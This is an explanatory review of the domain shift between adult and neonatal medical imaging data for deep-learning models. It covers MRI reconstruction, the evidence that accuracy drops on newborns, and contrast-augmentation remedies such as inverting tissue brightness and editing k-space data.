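# Domain shift from adult to neonatal data in deep-learning models: augmentation and domain-adversarial training as remedies

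## Background: applying a model trained on adults to newborns

Deep-learning models for medical images learn mostly from images of adults. Their accuracy often drops on images of newborns (neonates, babies in the first 28 days of life). Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, collected 20 studies that applied adult-trained models to children without adjustment. All but two reported lower accuracy on children, and the drop was largest at age two and under.

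Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow, so scanners often record only part of the data, and a neural network can turn this partial record into a full image. In *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization*, Moore, Leijser and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on 50 adult brain scans and ran it on 30 newborn scans. With a quarter of the data recorded, its images scored 0.866 for newborns and 0.938 for adults on a measure of similarity to a complete scan, where 1 is a perfect match. The network had learned from adult brains, in which white matter is darker than grey matter on this type of scan, whereas in newborns it is lighter.

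Researchers have tried two main remedies that need few or no newborn scans. One is to alter the adult training images to resemble newborn images. The other is to train the network so that its internal features do not reveal which population an image came from.

### How an MRI scanner makes an image

During an MRI scan, magnetic pulses make the body give off a weak radio signal, which a receiver coil near the body picks up. The timing of the pulses determines which tissues look bright. On a T1-weighted image, fat is bright and watery tissue is dark, whereas watery tissue is bright on a T2-weighted image.

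The coil does not record a picture. It records spatial frequencies, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, and this raw record is k-space. The centre of k-space carries broad areas of light and dark, and the outer parts carry edges and fine detail. When the scanner has recorded all of k-space, an inverse Fourier transform converts the record *k* into an estimate of the image *m*:

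$$\hat{m} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(k)$$

Modern scanners use several coils at once. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so coil *i* records a differently weighted version of the same image, where $S_i$ is the coil's sensitivity at each point:

$$k_i = \mathcal{F}(S_i m) + \text{noise}$$

A common way to combine the data from the coils is to compute one image per coil, square the values at each point, add them up and take the square root. In *fastMRI*, Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018) used this method to make the reference images for their public collection of raw knee and brain scans, from which Moore and colleagues took their adult data.

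Collecting fewer k-space samples shortens the scan. At an acceleration factor R of 4, the scanner collects about a quarter of the samples, and at R = 8 about an eighth. In the fastMRI test data, the centre of k-space is fully sampled (8% of all lines at R = 4, 4% at R = 8) and the rest is sampled sparsely. The gaps cause aliasing, in which false copies of the anatomy overlap the real one. With a single coil, infinitely many images are consistent with the incomplete data, and the reconstruction method has to select one. Older methods use a general rule, for example that brightness should change abruptly in few places. A network instead relies on the images in its training set, which is how adult anatomy can distort a newborn's scan. Several coils supply extra information, but according to Zbontar and colleagues, clinics usually obtain an acceleration of only two to three from them.

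Researchers usually test a reconstruction network by deleting k-space lines from a fully sampled scan and comparing the network's output with the image reconstructed from the full data, so the test requires complete raw data.

### Why newborn data are scarce

Moore and colleagues knew of no public dataset of raw newborn k-space, and they tested their networks on scans from a cohort study at the Alberta Children's Hospital. There are large collections of finished newborn images. *dHCP Neonatal Data Release*, from the Developing Human Connectome Project, describes 887 datasets from 783 infants. But finished images are a poor substitute for raw data because the scanner's software has already processed them, so, as Zbontar and colleagues point out, a Fourier transform of the image does not recover what the coils measured. Some of that processing, such as the zeros that scanners often add to pad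 k-space, can also inflate the networks' scores, so Moore and colleagues removed the padding from their newborn data.

Public imaging datasets beyond k-space also contain few children. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public imaging datasets. In the 117 that gave enough information about age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients (less than 1%) were under 18, while children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. For MRI, there were 295 adult images for every child's image. One dataset of newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen, BONBID-HIE, supplied 77% of the children's MRI images, so healthy newborns are even rarer in these sources.

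Ethical rules also limit what researchers can release. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study of infants aged 2 and 9 months, made data public only from families who had agreed to share it. Its ethical approval ruled out publishing raw data from any infant recruited in neonatal intensive care.

Labelling newborn scans is also slow and requires specialists. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of MRI Skull-stripping Trained on Adult Data to Newborns*, by Omidi, Mohammadshahi and colleagues, deals with skull-stripping, the task of marking which parts of a head scan are brain. Marking one whole newborn volume by hand takes more than eight hours. The team had 12 newborn scans and labelled ten slices in each of five, purely for testing. *Baby Open Brains*, which presents an open dataset of expert-reviewed brain labels from 71 scanning visits by 51 infants,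 reports that each label demands extensive anatomical knowledge.

### Three kinds of domain shift

The population that supplies the training data is the source domain, here adults. The population to which someone then applies the model is the target domain, here newborns. Let *x* stand for an input, such as a chest X-ray, and *y* for the outcome that the model should predict, such as an enlarged heart. The distribution *P(x, y)* describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. Domain shift means that this distribution differs between source and target. It factors in two ways:

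$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

When the inputs shift, *P(x)* changes while *P(y | x)* stays the same. In skull-stripping, for example, the brightness of white and grey matter is reversed in newborns, but both should still be labelled as brain. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) lists age among the differences that can cause such a shift. It shows that in theory a model fitted to one population remains valid for another, but only if the training data cover the range of cases in the target population. Newborn brains lie largely outside the adult range, so this result gives little assurance here. Adult software can fail on images outside that range. In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022), it marked a healthy 4-month-old girl's thymus, a gland that is large in babies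 and shrinks later in life, as diseased lung on a chest X-ray.

**Outcomes can differ in how common they are**, so that *P(y)* changes while *P(x | y)* stays the same. Lung cancer, for example, is practically unknown in newborns, so software that looks for lung nodules will find far fewer real ones in a neonatal ward than in an adult clinic. In Shin and colleagues' 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18, only 16 (0.7%) showed a nodule. The software caught 15 of them and correctly cleared 96.6% of the images without one, yet only about one in six of its nodule alarms was correct. If 10% of the images had contained a nodule, the same two rates would have made about three in four alarms correct. When the new frequencies are known, developers can correct for this shift by weighting each training example by $P_t(y)/P_s(y)$, the frequency of its outcome in the target domain divided by that in the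 source domain.

**A shift in what an input implies** changes *P(y | x)* itself. Radiologists judge heart size by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. According to Shin and colleagues, a normal ratio is below 50% in adults and below 60% in newborns, so a ratio of 55% indicates an enlarged heart in an adult but a normal one in a newborn. Making adult and newborn images look alike does not remove this difference. Erdman and colleagues trained heart-size classifiers on adults and tested them on healthy children aged 0 to 10. The classifiers gave more false alarms the younger the child was, and matching the brightness distribution of the images did not reduce them.

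The remaining factor, *P(x | y)*, changes when the same disease looks different in the two populations. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes this separately as conditional shift. Terminology varies a good deal. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) uses the standard machine-learning names covariate, label and concept shift for the three kinds above, while Castro and colleagues prefer population, prevalence and annotation shift. They also distinguish acquisition shift, which comes from the scanner or its settings rather than the patient. Newborn data can easily combine several of these shifts, since a children's hospital may have its own scanner and scanning protocol as well as younger patients.

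### Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

Domain adaptation fits a model to a target domain using some data from that domain, labelled or unlabelled. Omidi and colleagues did this by training on 359 labelled adult scans together with unlabelled newborn scans. Domain generalisation trains a model to work on a target domain without using any data from it. Moore and colleagues took this approach, keeping newborn scans out of training, validation and the choice of settings. However, they used general knowledge of how newborn scans look to alter their adult images, so the target was not wholly unknown to them.

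The difference affects how comparable the results are. An adapted model may have adjusted to the hospital and scanner that its newborn scans came from, as well as to newborns in general. A model trained for generalisation cannot adjust in this way, so its task is harder.

### Latent features and the U-Net

Between its input and output, a network computes many intermediate numbers that represent the image. Adversarial training acts on these numbers, which are called latent features. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced a network for outlining cells and other structures in microscope images, and the structure of that network shows where latent features are located.

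The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. After every two rounds of filtering, the encoder keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps, and the next round doubles the number of channels. Four such steps turn 64 detailed maps into 1,024 coarse ones. These coarse maps form the bottleneck, where the features summarise large regions of the image but retain little information about exact positions.

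The second half, the decoder, enlarges the maps step by step and halves the number of channels each time. A final layer converts the 64 numbers at each pixel into a score for each class, such as brain or not brain. Because the bottleneck has lost fine detail, skip connections copy the encoder's maps to the decoder stage of matching resolution. An image therefore influences the output by several routes, only one of which runs through the bottleneck.

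Omidi and colleagues used a three-dimensional version of this design for skull-stripping. Zbontar and colleagues used a U-Net as a baseline for reconstruction, where the network takes an image with aliasing and outputs a cleaned-up image instead of class scores.

### Scores for outlines and for images

For tasks such as skull-stripping, the usual score is the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the model marks as brain and *B* is the set that an expert marks, then

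$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The score is 0 when the two regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Two regions of 100 voxels each that share 90 voxels score 0.9.

For reconstruction, *Fast MRI Reconstruction Using Deep Learning-based Compressed Sensing* (2024), a systematic review, found that most studies report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) or the structural similarity index (SSIM). PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the reconstructed image $\hat{v}$ and the reference *v*, and expresses it in decibels relative to the brightest value in the reference:

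$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\max(v)^2}{\text{MSE}(\hat{v}, v)}$$

A higher PSNR is better. For the same reference image, a gain of 3 dB means that the squared error has fallen by a factor of $10^{3/10} \approx 2$. Consistent with this, when Zbontar and colleagues tested a classical method on single-coil knee scans, its best PSNR fell from 31.4 dB at R = 4 to 28.4 dB at R = 8, and the squared error, relative to the brightness of the image, rose 1.9-fold. PSNR also depends on the brightest value in each reference image, so equal PSNRs on an adult and a newborn scan need not mean equal errors.

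SSIM compares small patches of the two images, 7×7 pixels in the fastMRI work, and averages the results. For a patch *a* of the reconstruction and the matching patch *b* of the reference, it is a product of two fractions:

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two patches. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The first fraction is highest when the patches are equally bright, and the second is high when they have similar contrast, with light and dark in the same places. SSIM runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

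The two scores can disagree. Squared error tends to favour smooth images over sharp ones, and Zbontar and colleagues advise reporting other measures alongside it. A good score also does not guarantee that a doctor can use the image. At R = 8, Moore and colleagues' best model raised SSIM on newborn scans from 0.766 to 0.848, but a neonatal specialist examined the images and judged them inadequate for clinical interpretation.

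## How newborn data differ from adult data, and how much accuracy is lost

### Myelin, water and reversed contrast

Adult white matter is rich in myelin, a fatty sheath that forms around nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. In newborns, most fibres still lack myelin and the white matter contains more water. Dubois, Alison and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of the Neonatal Brain*, explain how this reverses the contrast between white and grey matter. After a radio pulse, hydrogen nuclei take a time T1 to realign with the scanner's magnetic field and a time T2 to fall out of step with one another. A short T1 makes a tissue bright on a T1-weighted image, while a short T2 makes it dark on a T2-weighted image. Water held within myelin has the shortest T1 and T2, so as myelin forms, both times fall faster in white matter than in grey matter, until the order of brightness reverses.

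According to Dubois and colleagues, the reversed contrast between grey and white matter lasts from birth to about 6 months, the two tissues are hard to tell apart from 8 to 12 months, and the adult pattern appears after that. The change appears first on T1-weighted images. On T2-weighted images, white matter begins to resemble an adult's from the ninth month and looks almost the same after 18 months, according to *Large Numbers for Small Children*. A result for "children under two" can therefore pool brains with reversed, very low and adult-like contrast. Inverting the contrast of adult images suits the first six months but would be wrong for a child of 18 months.

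For skull-stripping, the reversed brightness of white and grey matter in newborn scans is an input shift. Image editing can imitate this difference more directly than the others, because software can swap the brightness of the two tissues once their voxels are labelled.

Reversing the contrast of adult images only approximates newborn contrast. Omidi and colleagues note that newborn contrast is also weaker, and very poor in some areas, because different fibres gain myelin at different times. Some newborn white matter already has myelin. In *Magnetic Resonance Imaging of the Neonatal Brain*, Ariyapadi, Garavatti and Inder (2026) describe the posterior limb of the internal capsule, a deep bundle that carries movement signals and is normally bright on T1-weighted images by full-term birth. It is also bright in adults, so inverting all white matter turns it dark. In a real newborn, loss of this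 bright signal is a sign of severe injury from lack of oxygen. The error hardly affects a network that only outlines the brain, but a network trained on such images to detect injury could learn to classify one of the main warning signs as normal.

### Size, noise, motion and scanner settings

According to Dubois and colleagues, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, grows from about 200 to 600 cubic centimetres between the ages of 1 and 24 months, and its surface area grows from about 700 to 2,000 square centimetres. All the folds are visible at term but are not yet as deep or complex as in adults, according to *Pediatric Brain Maturation and Migration Disorders*. In a small brain, more voxels contain two tissues and have a brightness between the two. Smaller voxels reduce this blurring, but each one contains less tissue and gives less signal. Dubois and colleagues report that a receiver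 coil fitted to a newborn's head can more than double the signal-to-noise ratio in some brain regions.

Babies also move during scans. In most centres, researchers are not allowed to sedate healthy full-term infants, so some teams limit a session to 30 to 45 minutes and others use scanning methods that tolerate motion. When the head moves, the scanner acquires different parts of k-space with the head in different positions, and the image is blurred or contains ghost copies.

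Newborn scans also differ from adult scans in size, noise and motion, and editing can imitate each difference to some degree. Software can shrink an adult image, add noise to its k-space, or simulate motion by combining k-space data from copies of the image in slightly different positions. Newborn proportions and folding are harder to imitate because they require a model of how the anatomy differs. Moore and colleagues kept their edit simple to save computing time. It changed brightness and softened tissue boundaries but did not explicitly model anatomy or motion.

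Scanner settings cause an acquisition shift that editing adult images cannot always correct, because a network cannot reliably recover contrast that the scanner did not record. *Development of neonatal-specific sequences for portable ultralow field magnetic resonance brain imaging* tested a portable 64-millitesla scanner, which has about a fiftieth of the field strength of a 3-tesla hospital scanner. With the manufacturer's standard adult T1 settings, the images did not distinguish cortex, white matter, deep grey matter or the fluid-filled ventricles in any of the four infants scanned. These T1 scans invert the tissue's magnetisation and then wait for it to recover. White matter without myelin recovers slowly, so its signal is still negative at the waiting time chosen for adults, and signals cancel where the sign changes. The adult T2 settings also separated cortex from white matter poorly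 in all three infants scanned with them. One of these infants, born at full term, had a small stroke that was invisible with the adult settings and faintly visible with settings designed for newborns.

### Organs, diseases and normal findings

Outside the brain, differences in shape are often the larger problem. Laborie and colleagues describe a young child's chest as more barrel-shaped than an adult's, with smaller lungs. In infants, the lungs also look triangular on an X-ray, the diaphragm sits higher and the heart takes up more of the chest. Young children do not hold their breath on request, so their lungs often look hazy or blurred. The fat around the kidneys also changes with age, which can affect how well software finds the kidneys. These differences are input shifts when the task is to outline an organ. Warping adult images could imitate some of them if the developer knows the newborn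 shape.

Diseases differ in both frequency and appearance between newborns and adults. Ariyapadi and colleagues list injuries typical of babies born early, such as bleeding in the germinal matrix (a temporary layer of dividing cells deep in the brain) and damage to the white matter around the ventricles. An adult dataset may contain no examples of these injuries, and neither reweighting the training examples nor changing the brightness of healthy adult scans can supply them. The same disease can also look different at different ages, which is a conditional shift. In one study in Laborie and colleagues' review, lung nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children aged 4 to 17 and 11.0 mm in adults.

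Some differences change what an image means. Swelling and a lack of myelin both make tissue bright on a T2-weighted image, so bright white matter that could indicate disease in an adult can be normal in a newborn. Slightly wedge-shaped vertebrae are normal in growing children but resemble mild fractures. One program designed for adults caught only 46% of mild fractures at ages 5 to 18, partly because it could not distinguish them from normal wedging. Altering the adult images does not help in these cases unless someone also changes the labels.

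Labels can differ between datasets for reasons unrelated to the body, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification*, two networks trained on mostly adult recordings marked more than 90% of a set of children's recordings as abnormal. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on normal and abnormal recordings, was 0.508, where guessing gives 0.5. But the adult recordings were labeled by confirmed diagnosis and the children's by whether a murmur was audible. The children's recordings also came from mass screening and the adult ones mainly from clinics, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure was due to age.

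### Accuracy lost without adaptation

Laborie and colleagues searched for studies of patients under 21, covering January 2014 to June 2025, and selected their 20 studies from 5,642 abstracts. The table shows some of the results. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model detects. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

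| Task and measure | Adults | Children | Children tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining seven organs on CT (Dice, by organ) | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 | ages 0–2 |
| Outlining eleven organs on CT (mean Dice) | 0.81 | 0.73 | ages 0–16, 359 scans |
| Outlining lungs on X-rays (Dice) | 0.95 | 0.37 | under 2, 52 X-rays |
| The same | 0.95 | 0.83 | ages 2–10, 67 X-rays |
| The same | 0.95 | 0.94 | ages 11–17, 42 X-rays |
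| Outlining stroke damage on brain MRI (Dice, best network) | 0.79 | 0.57 | ages 1–4, 20 children |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep-learning system (sensitivity) | 95.5% | 53.1% | ages 4–17, 59 children |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, system with hand-designed features (sensitivity) | 83.9% | 68.4% | the same 59 children |
| Recognising pneumonia on X-rays (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.82 | ages 1–5, 5,856 X-rays |
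| Finding eight abnormalities on chest X-rays (accuracy) | 97–99% | 87.5% | ages 0–18, 2,273 X-rays |

*Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024) reports the lowest score in the table, a Dice of 0.07 for one organ at ages 0 to 2. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, reports mean Dice scores above 0.71 for the adult-only model on children's scans and describes its performance as satisfactory. An average over all ages can therefore hide failure at ages 0 to 2. Adding children's scans to the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

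The lung-outlining results show the same age gradient, but they come from a 2015 program that fits stored lung shapes to each new X-ray rather than using a neural network. Its score of 0.37 for children under two is good evidence that their lungs have a different shape, but weaker evidence of how accurate a modern network would be on their X-rays.

With both systems set to allow two false alarms per scan, the deep-learning system detected nodules better than the older one in adults but worse in children. The researchers attributed the deep-learning system's drop in accuracy to the smaller size of children's nodules. A test of a commercial system on 30 patients aged 12 to 18 supports this. On thin-slice scans, the system found 39% of all nodules, but 68% of those large enough for the software to be designed to find. No patient in these nodule studies was younger than four, so the studies show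 that accuracy can fall steeply even in older children but do not measure the loss in newborns.

Shin and colleagues tested chest X-ray software and found that 81.5% of its errors were in children aged two or under. Excluding this age group and disregarding enlarged hearts raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 96.9%, close to the adult figure. A later study of the same product found AUROC values of at least 0.97 for each of four conditions across all children. In the youngest group, however, the software detected only half the cases of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Lowering the score needed to trigger an alert from 15% to 11% increased this share only to 60%. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the product on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14, which excludes the infants among whom most of the errors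 had occurred.

Moore and colleagues tested a reconstruction model trained only on adults on scans of actual newborns, and it fell further behind its adult scores as the scanner data became sparser. From R = 4 to R = 8, the gap in SSIM grew from 0.07 to 0.15, and the gap in PSNR from 5.4 to 7.9 dB. The gap would be expected to widen if the network fills in missing data from what it has learned about adult brains, because more data are missing at R = 8. The weaker signal in newborn scans may also contribute, because noise does more harm when there are fewer samples. The adult and newborn scans also came from different hospitals, so the gap does not reflect age alone.

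### Exceptions and weaknesses in the evidence

Two of the 20 studies in the review found no drop in accuracy. In one, commercial software outlined organs on head-and-neck CT scans of 26 children aged 1 to 17 and a larger group of adults. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups when patients lay in a standard position. When they lay face down or with the head turned, it failed in both groups, with Dice scores as low as 0 to 0.1 for some organs. Position affected accuracy more than age did, though with only 26 children the study could have missed a moderate difference between the age groups.

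The other exception was a network that judges from ultrasound whether a thyroid nodule is malignant. It reached an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.929 in 128 young patients, against 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier adult studies. The young patients had a mean age of 15.5 years, when anatomy is close to an adult's. The result may not hold for all thyroid networks. In another study, with a median age of 17.5 years, a different network detected malignant nodules as well as it had in adults but correctly identified only 36% of the benign ones, compared with 52% in adults.

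A brain-segmentation network seems to be a third exception, although the review does not count it as one. It scored a Dice of 0.82 on children aged 2 to 4 but only 0.715 to 0.760 on adults. The comparison is weak because the scores come from different datasets with different reference labels, and the children's test set was only a fifth of a group of 30. The children's age may explain the good result, since white matter is already brighter than grey matter on T1-weighted images by then. The review's only other MRI study, on stroke damage, also tested children older than one, so none of the 20 studies measured how reversed contrast affects a network.

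The review includes few newborns. The youngest groups with separate scores run from birth to age two or four, and a baby in its first 28 days may differ from a toddler as much as the toddler does from an adult. Many cohorts are also small, and results can be unstable. In one group of networks that outline the lungs, the best adult-trained design scored at least 0.92 in every age group on a set of 203 X-rays, but versions trained with adult data scored between 0.64 and 0.88 on 11 held-out X-rays of children under two.

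The studies are less independent than their number would imply, because some of them share data. Laborie and colleagues count 16 distinct datasets because three were used in more than one study. Their tables show further overlap. Both pneumonia studies used the same 5,856 X-rays from Guangzhou, and both studies of abdominal organs used the same public collection of 359 CT scans.

A more serious difficulty is separating the effect of age from other differences between datasets. In several studies the adult score comes from the manufacturer or an earlier publication, and so from other hospitals and scanners. Most imaging models lose accuracy at a new hospital even when the patients are similar in age, as Laborie and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons between age groups within one study are more convincing. Shin and colleagues used the same software at the same two hospitals throughout, and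 the errors still clustered in the youngest children.

### Seizure detection in adults and children

An older experiment, reported in *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), tested transfer between children and adults in both directions. The researchers trained networks to recognise the start of a seizure in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from scalp electrodes. The recordings came from 5,076 patients at a children's hospital and 7,363 at a neighbouring adult hospital. The training labels came from notes that technicians and trainees had made during routine care, and the test labels came from a specialist. The researchers trained one network for children and one for adults on 12-second clips, and another such pair on 60-second clips.

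| Length of clip | Trained on children, tested on adults | Trained on adults, tested on children |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | AUROC falls by 0.26 | AUROC falls by 0.04 |
| 60 seconds | AUROC falls by 0.07 | AUROC falls by 0.14 |

Training on adults and testing on children worked much better than the reverse with short clips, but worse with long ones. The patients and hospitals were the same, so which direction worked better depended on clip length. Saab and colleagues suggest that children's seizures more often involve the whole brain from the start and are easy to spot quickly, while adults' seizures more often begin in one place and develop slowly. This could explain why a network trained on short clips from children did badly on adults, but it does not explain the reversal with long clips. The children's test set contained only 52 seizures, so chance may account for some of the smaller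 differences.

Differences between hospitals were about as large as those between age groups. On recordings from Temple University Hospital, the Stanford network's AUROC was 0.04 lower than that of a network trained on Temple data. On Stanford recordings, the Temple network's AUROC was 0.24 lower than the Stanford network's. Newborns were probably rare in the experiment because every recording needed 19 electrodes, which excluded premature infants and others whose heads were too small.

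### Infant brains weeks and months apart

Domain shift can also arise within infancy. Lin, Kebiri and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for fODF Estimation in Infant Brains*, studied diffusion MRI, which measures how easily water moves in different directions. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the scan shows which way the fibres run. Conventional methods need measurements in many directions to separate fibres that cross within a voxel. Lin and colleagues trained three kinds of network to do this with as few as six directions, using the conventional result from the full scan as the reference.

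The first comparison was between two groups of babies from the Developing Human Connectome Project who differed in age by only a few weeks: 105 scanned at 33 to 38 weeks and 105 at 41 to 45 weeks. These are postmenstrual ages, counted from the mother's last period, so the due date falls at 40 weeks. Networks trained on the older group lost little accuracy on the younger one, but networks trained on the younger group lost considerably more on the older one, especially where two fibre bundles cross. All the babies were scanned on the same scanner with the same protocol, so the difference is more likely to come from development than from equipment.

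The reference was uncertain, however. When Lin and colleagues split each newborn scan into two halves and applied one conventional method to both, the halves agreed on only 44% of the voxels in which either showed two fibre directions. With a second conventional method, agreement rose to 56% and the effect of age was smaller. Part of the measured shift therefore depends on which method is used as the reference.

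Accuracy fell more when networks moved between datasets than when they moved between these age groups. Lin and colleagues trained networks on the newborn project and tested them on the Baby Connectome Project, whose participants were 2 to 24 months old, and then did the reverse. Among other measures, they used the correlation between predicted and reference fibre patterns, where 1 is perfect. Networks trained and tested on the older babies reached about 0.90 to 0.96. Networks trained on newborns reached 0.77 to 0.83 on the older babies with six directions, and those trained on the older babies reached 0.74 to 0.79 on newborns. In this last test, the weakest network's estimates of how strongly the fibres line up were also off by 0.40 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

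Moving from older to younger babies was easier than the reverse within the newborn project, but harder between the two projects. As with the EEG networks, neither direction is always safer, and the performance of an adult-trained network on newborns cannot be predicted from these results. The two projects also differed in scanner manufacturer and scanning protocol, as well as in the babies' ages. Lin and colleagues suggest controlled studies in larger groups of children to separate the effects of development from those of equipment.

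## Changing adult training images to resemble newborn images

### Why an edited image is a useful new example

A labelled training example is a pair: an input *x* and its correct answer *y*. If an edit *T* changes the input but not the correct answer, then *T(x)* and *y* form a second valid example, and nobody has to label it. A network *f* that trains on *N* adult examples and their edited copies minimises the average

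$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),\,y_n\big)+\ell\big(f(T(x_n)),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. A network trained only on adult T1-weighted scans can find the brain partly by its bright white matter, because this shortcut works on every adult. The shortcut fails on edited copies in which the white matter is dark. Training on both therefore favours cues that work on both, such as the outline of the brain, and these cues are also more likely to work on newborns.

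Skull-stripping labels stay valid under any change of brightness, because the same voxels are still brain. In reconstruction, the correct answer is an image made from the full k-space data, so researchers have to change the contrast before deleting k-space lines to give the input and the reference the same contrast. If only the input changed, the network would learn to turn newborn contrast back into adult contrast.

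Editing a scan's brightness leaves the anatomy unchanged, so the 50 adult scans on which Moore and colleagues trained their network still show 50 adult brains.

### Contrast inversion

Omidi and colleagues inverted the contrast of adult T1-weighted scans for their skull-stripping network. Let *C(i)* be the brightness of voxel *i*, and let *M* be a mask that covers the white and grey matter. The new brightness is

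$$\bar{C}(i)=\begin{cases}\max_{j\in M}C(j)-C(i) & \text{if } i\in M\\ C(i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the brightest voxel in the mask has a value of 200, white matter 180 and grey matter 120. Suppose also the fluid around the brain, which lies outside the mask, has a value of 30.

| Tissue | Adult scan | After inversion |
|---|---|---|
| White matter | 180 | 200 − 180 = 20 |
| Grey matter | 120 | 200 − 120 = 80 |
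| Fluid | 30 | 30 |

Grey matter is now brighter than white matter, as in a newborn, and no structure has moved, so the adult brain mask still fits. However, the result has two errors. Newborn contrast is weaker than adult contrast, but the inversion keeps the difference of 60 between the two tissues and raises their ratio from 1.5 to 4. It also makes white matter darker than fluid, which is the darkest of the three in a real newborn T1-weighted scan. A gentler formula, such as 140 − 0.4*C*, would avoid both errors in this example, giving 68 for white matter and 92 for grey matter.

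The edge of the mask causes another error. A voxel that is half grey matter and half fluid has a value of 75. If the mask includes it, its new value is 125, which is brighter than pure grey matter, so the edited brain can have a thin bright rim that newborn brains lack. The formula also depends on a single voxel, so if one stray voxel in the mask had a value of 260, white matter would become 80 instead of 20, and grey matter 140 instead of 80.

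Most of these errors probably matter little for skull-stripping. The rim may matter more because it lies on the boundary the network has to find. The method also requires a mask of white and grey matter for every training scan. Omidi and colleagues used the public Calgary-Campinas collection, which supplies these masks for all 359 adults.

### Editing raw scanner data

Reconstruction networks take k-space data as input, so changing tissue brightness requires converting the data to an image, editing it, and converting it back. Moore and colleagues did this slice by slice for T2-weighted scans. They estimated the tissues from brightness alone, without masks.

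1. An inverse Fourier transform converts the k-space data from each coil into an image.
2. The software combines the coil images into one, using coil sensitivities that a method called ESPIRiT estimates from the data. The simpler square-root method used for reference images would not do here, because it discards information needed to separate the coils again.
3. It sets aside the darkest pixels, which are mostly background and skull.
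4. It divides the remaining pixels into three clusters by brightness, using k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with three centre values, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels and repeats. In an adult T2-weighted scan, the darkest cluster is roughly white matter, the middle one grey matter and the brightest one fluid.
5. It inverts the brightness of the white and grey matter clusters, so that white matter becomes the lighter of the two, as in newborns.
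6. It smooths the image to soften the boundaries between tissues.
7. It rescales the brightness of white and grey matter to be closer to that of newborn scans.
8. It multiplies the edited image $\tilde{m}$ by the sensitivity $S_i$ of each coil and applies a Fourier transform, which gives new k-space data for that coil: $\tilde{k}_i=\mathcal{F}(S_i\tilde{m})$.

The training procedure then deleted k-space lines from the edited and original data in the same way. Each batch contained a slice and its edited copy, so the network was trained on both contrasts equally often.

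The clustering ignores where a pixel is, which leads to mistakes. It usually put layers of the scalp in the fluid cluster. This did little harm because steps 5 and 7 leave fluid unchanged, but the scalp kept its adult brightness. A less obvious problem is that pixels on a boundary can be misclassified. For example, if the cluster centres are 80 for white matter, 130 for grey matter and 220 for fluid, a pixel that is half white matter and half fluid has a value of 150, which is closest to 130, so the software treats it as grey matter. Such pixels form thin bands around the ventricles, which smoothing blurs but does not remove.

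Smoothing may have a drawback, because it removes fine detail from the images that the network learns to produce. At R = 4, a neonatal specialist found higher contrast in newborn images from the adult-only network than in those from the network trained on both original and edited scans. Smoothing could explain this, but Moore and colleagues did not test the steps separately.

The method changes neither anatomy nor motion, so the network still fills gaps in k-space with what it has learned from adult brains, although the training images now have two contrasts.

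### Synthetic images from a Gaussian mixture model

A developer can also discard the brightness of the adult scan altogether and keep only its label map, which records the tissue at each voxel. Software then invents the brightness. For each label *L*, it draws a mean $\mu_L$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_L$ at random, and then draws the brightness of every voxel *v* with that label from a normal distribution:

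$$G(v)\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{L(v)},\,\sigma_{L(v)}^2\big)$$

The image's brightness values follow a Gaussian mixture, with one bell curve for each tissue. The software usually also deforms the label map and adds noise, blur and uneven brightness. Because the image is generated from the label map, the labels fit it exactly.

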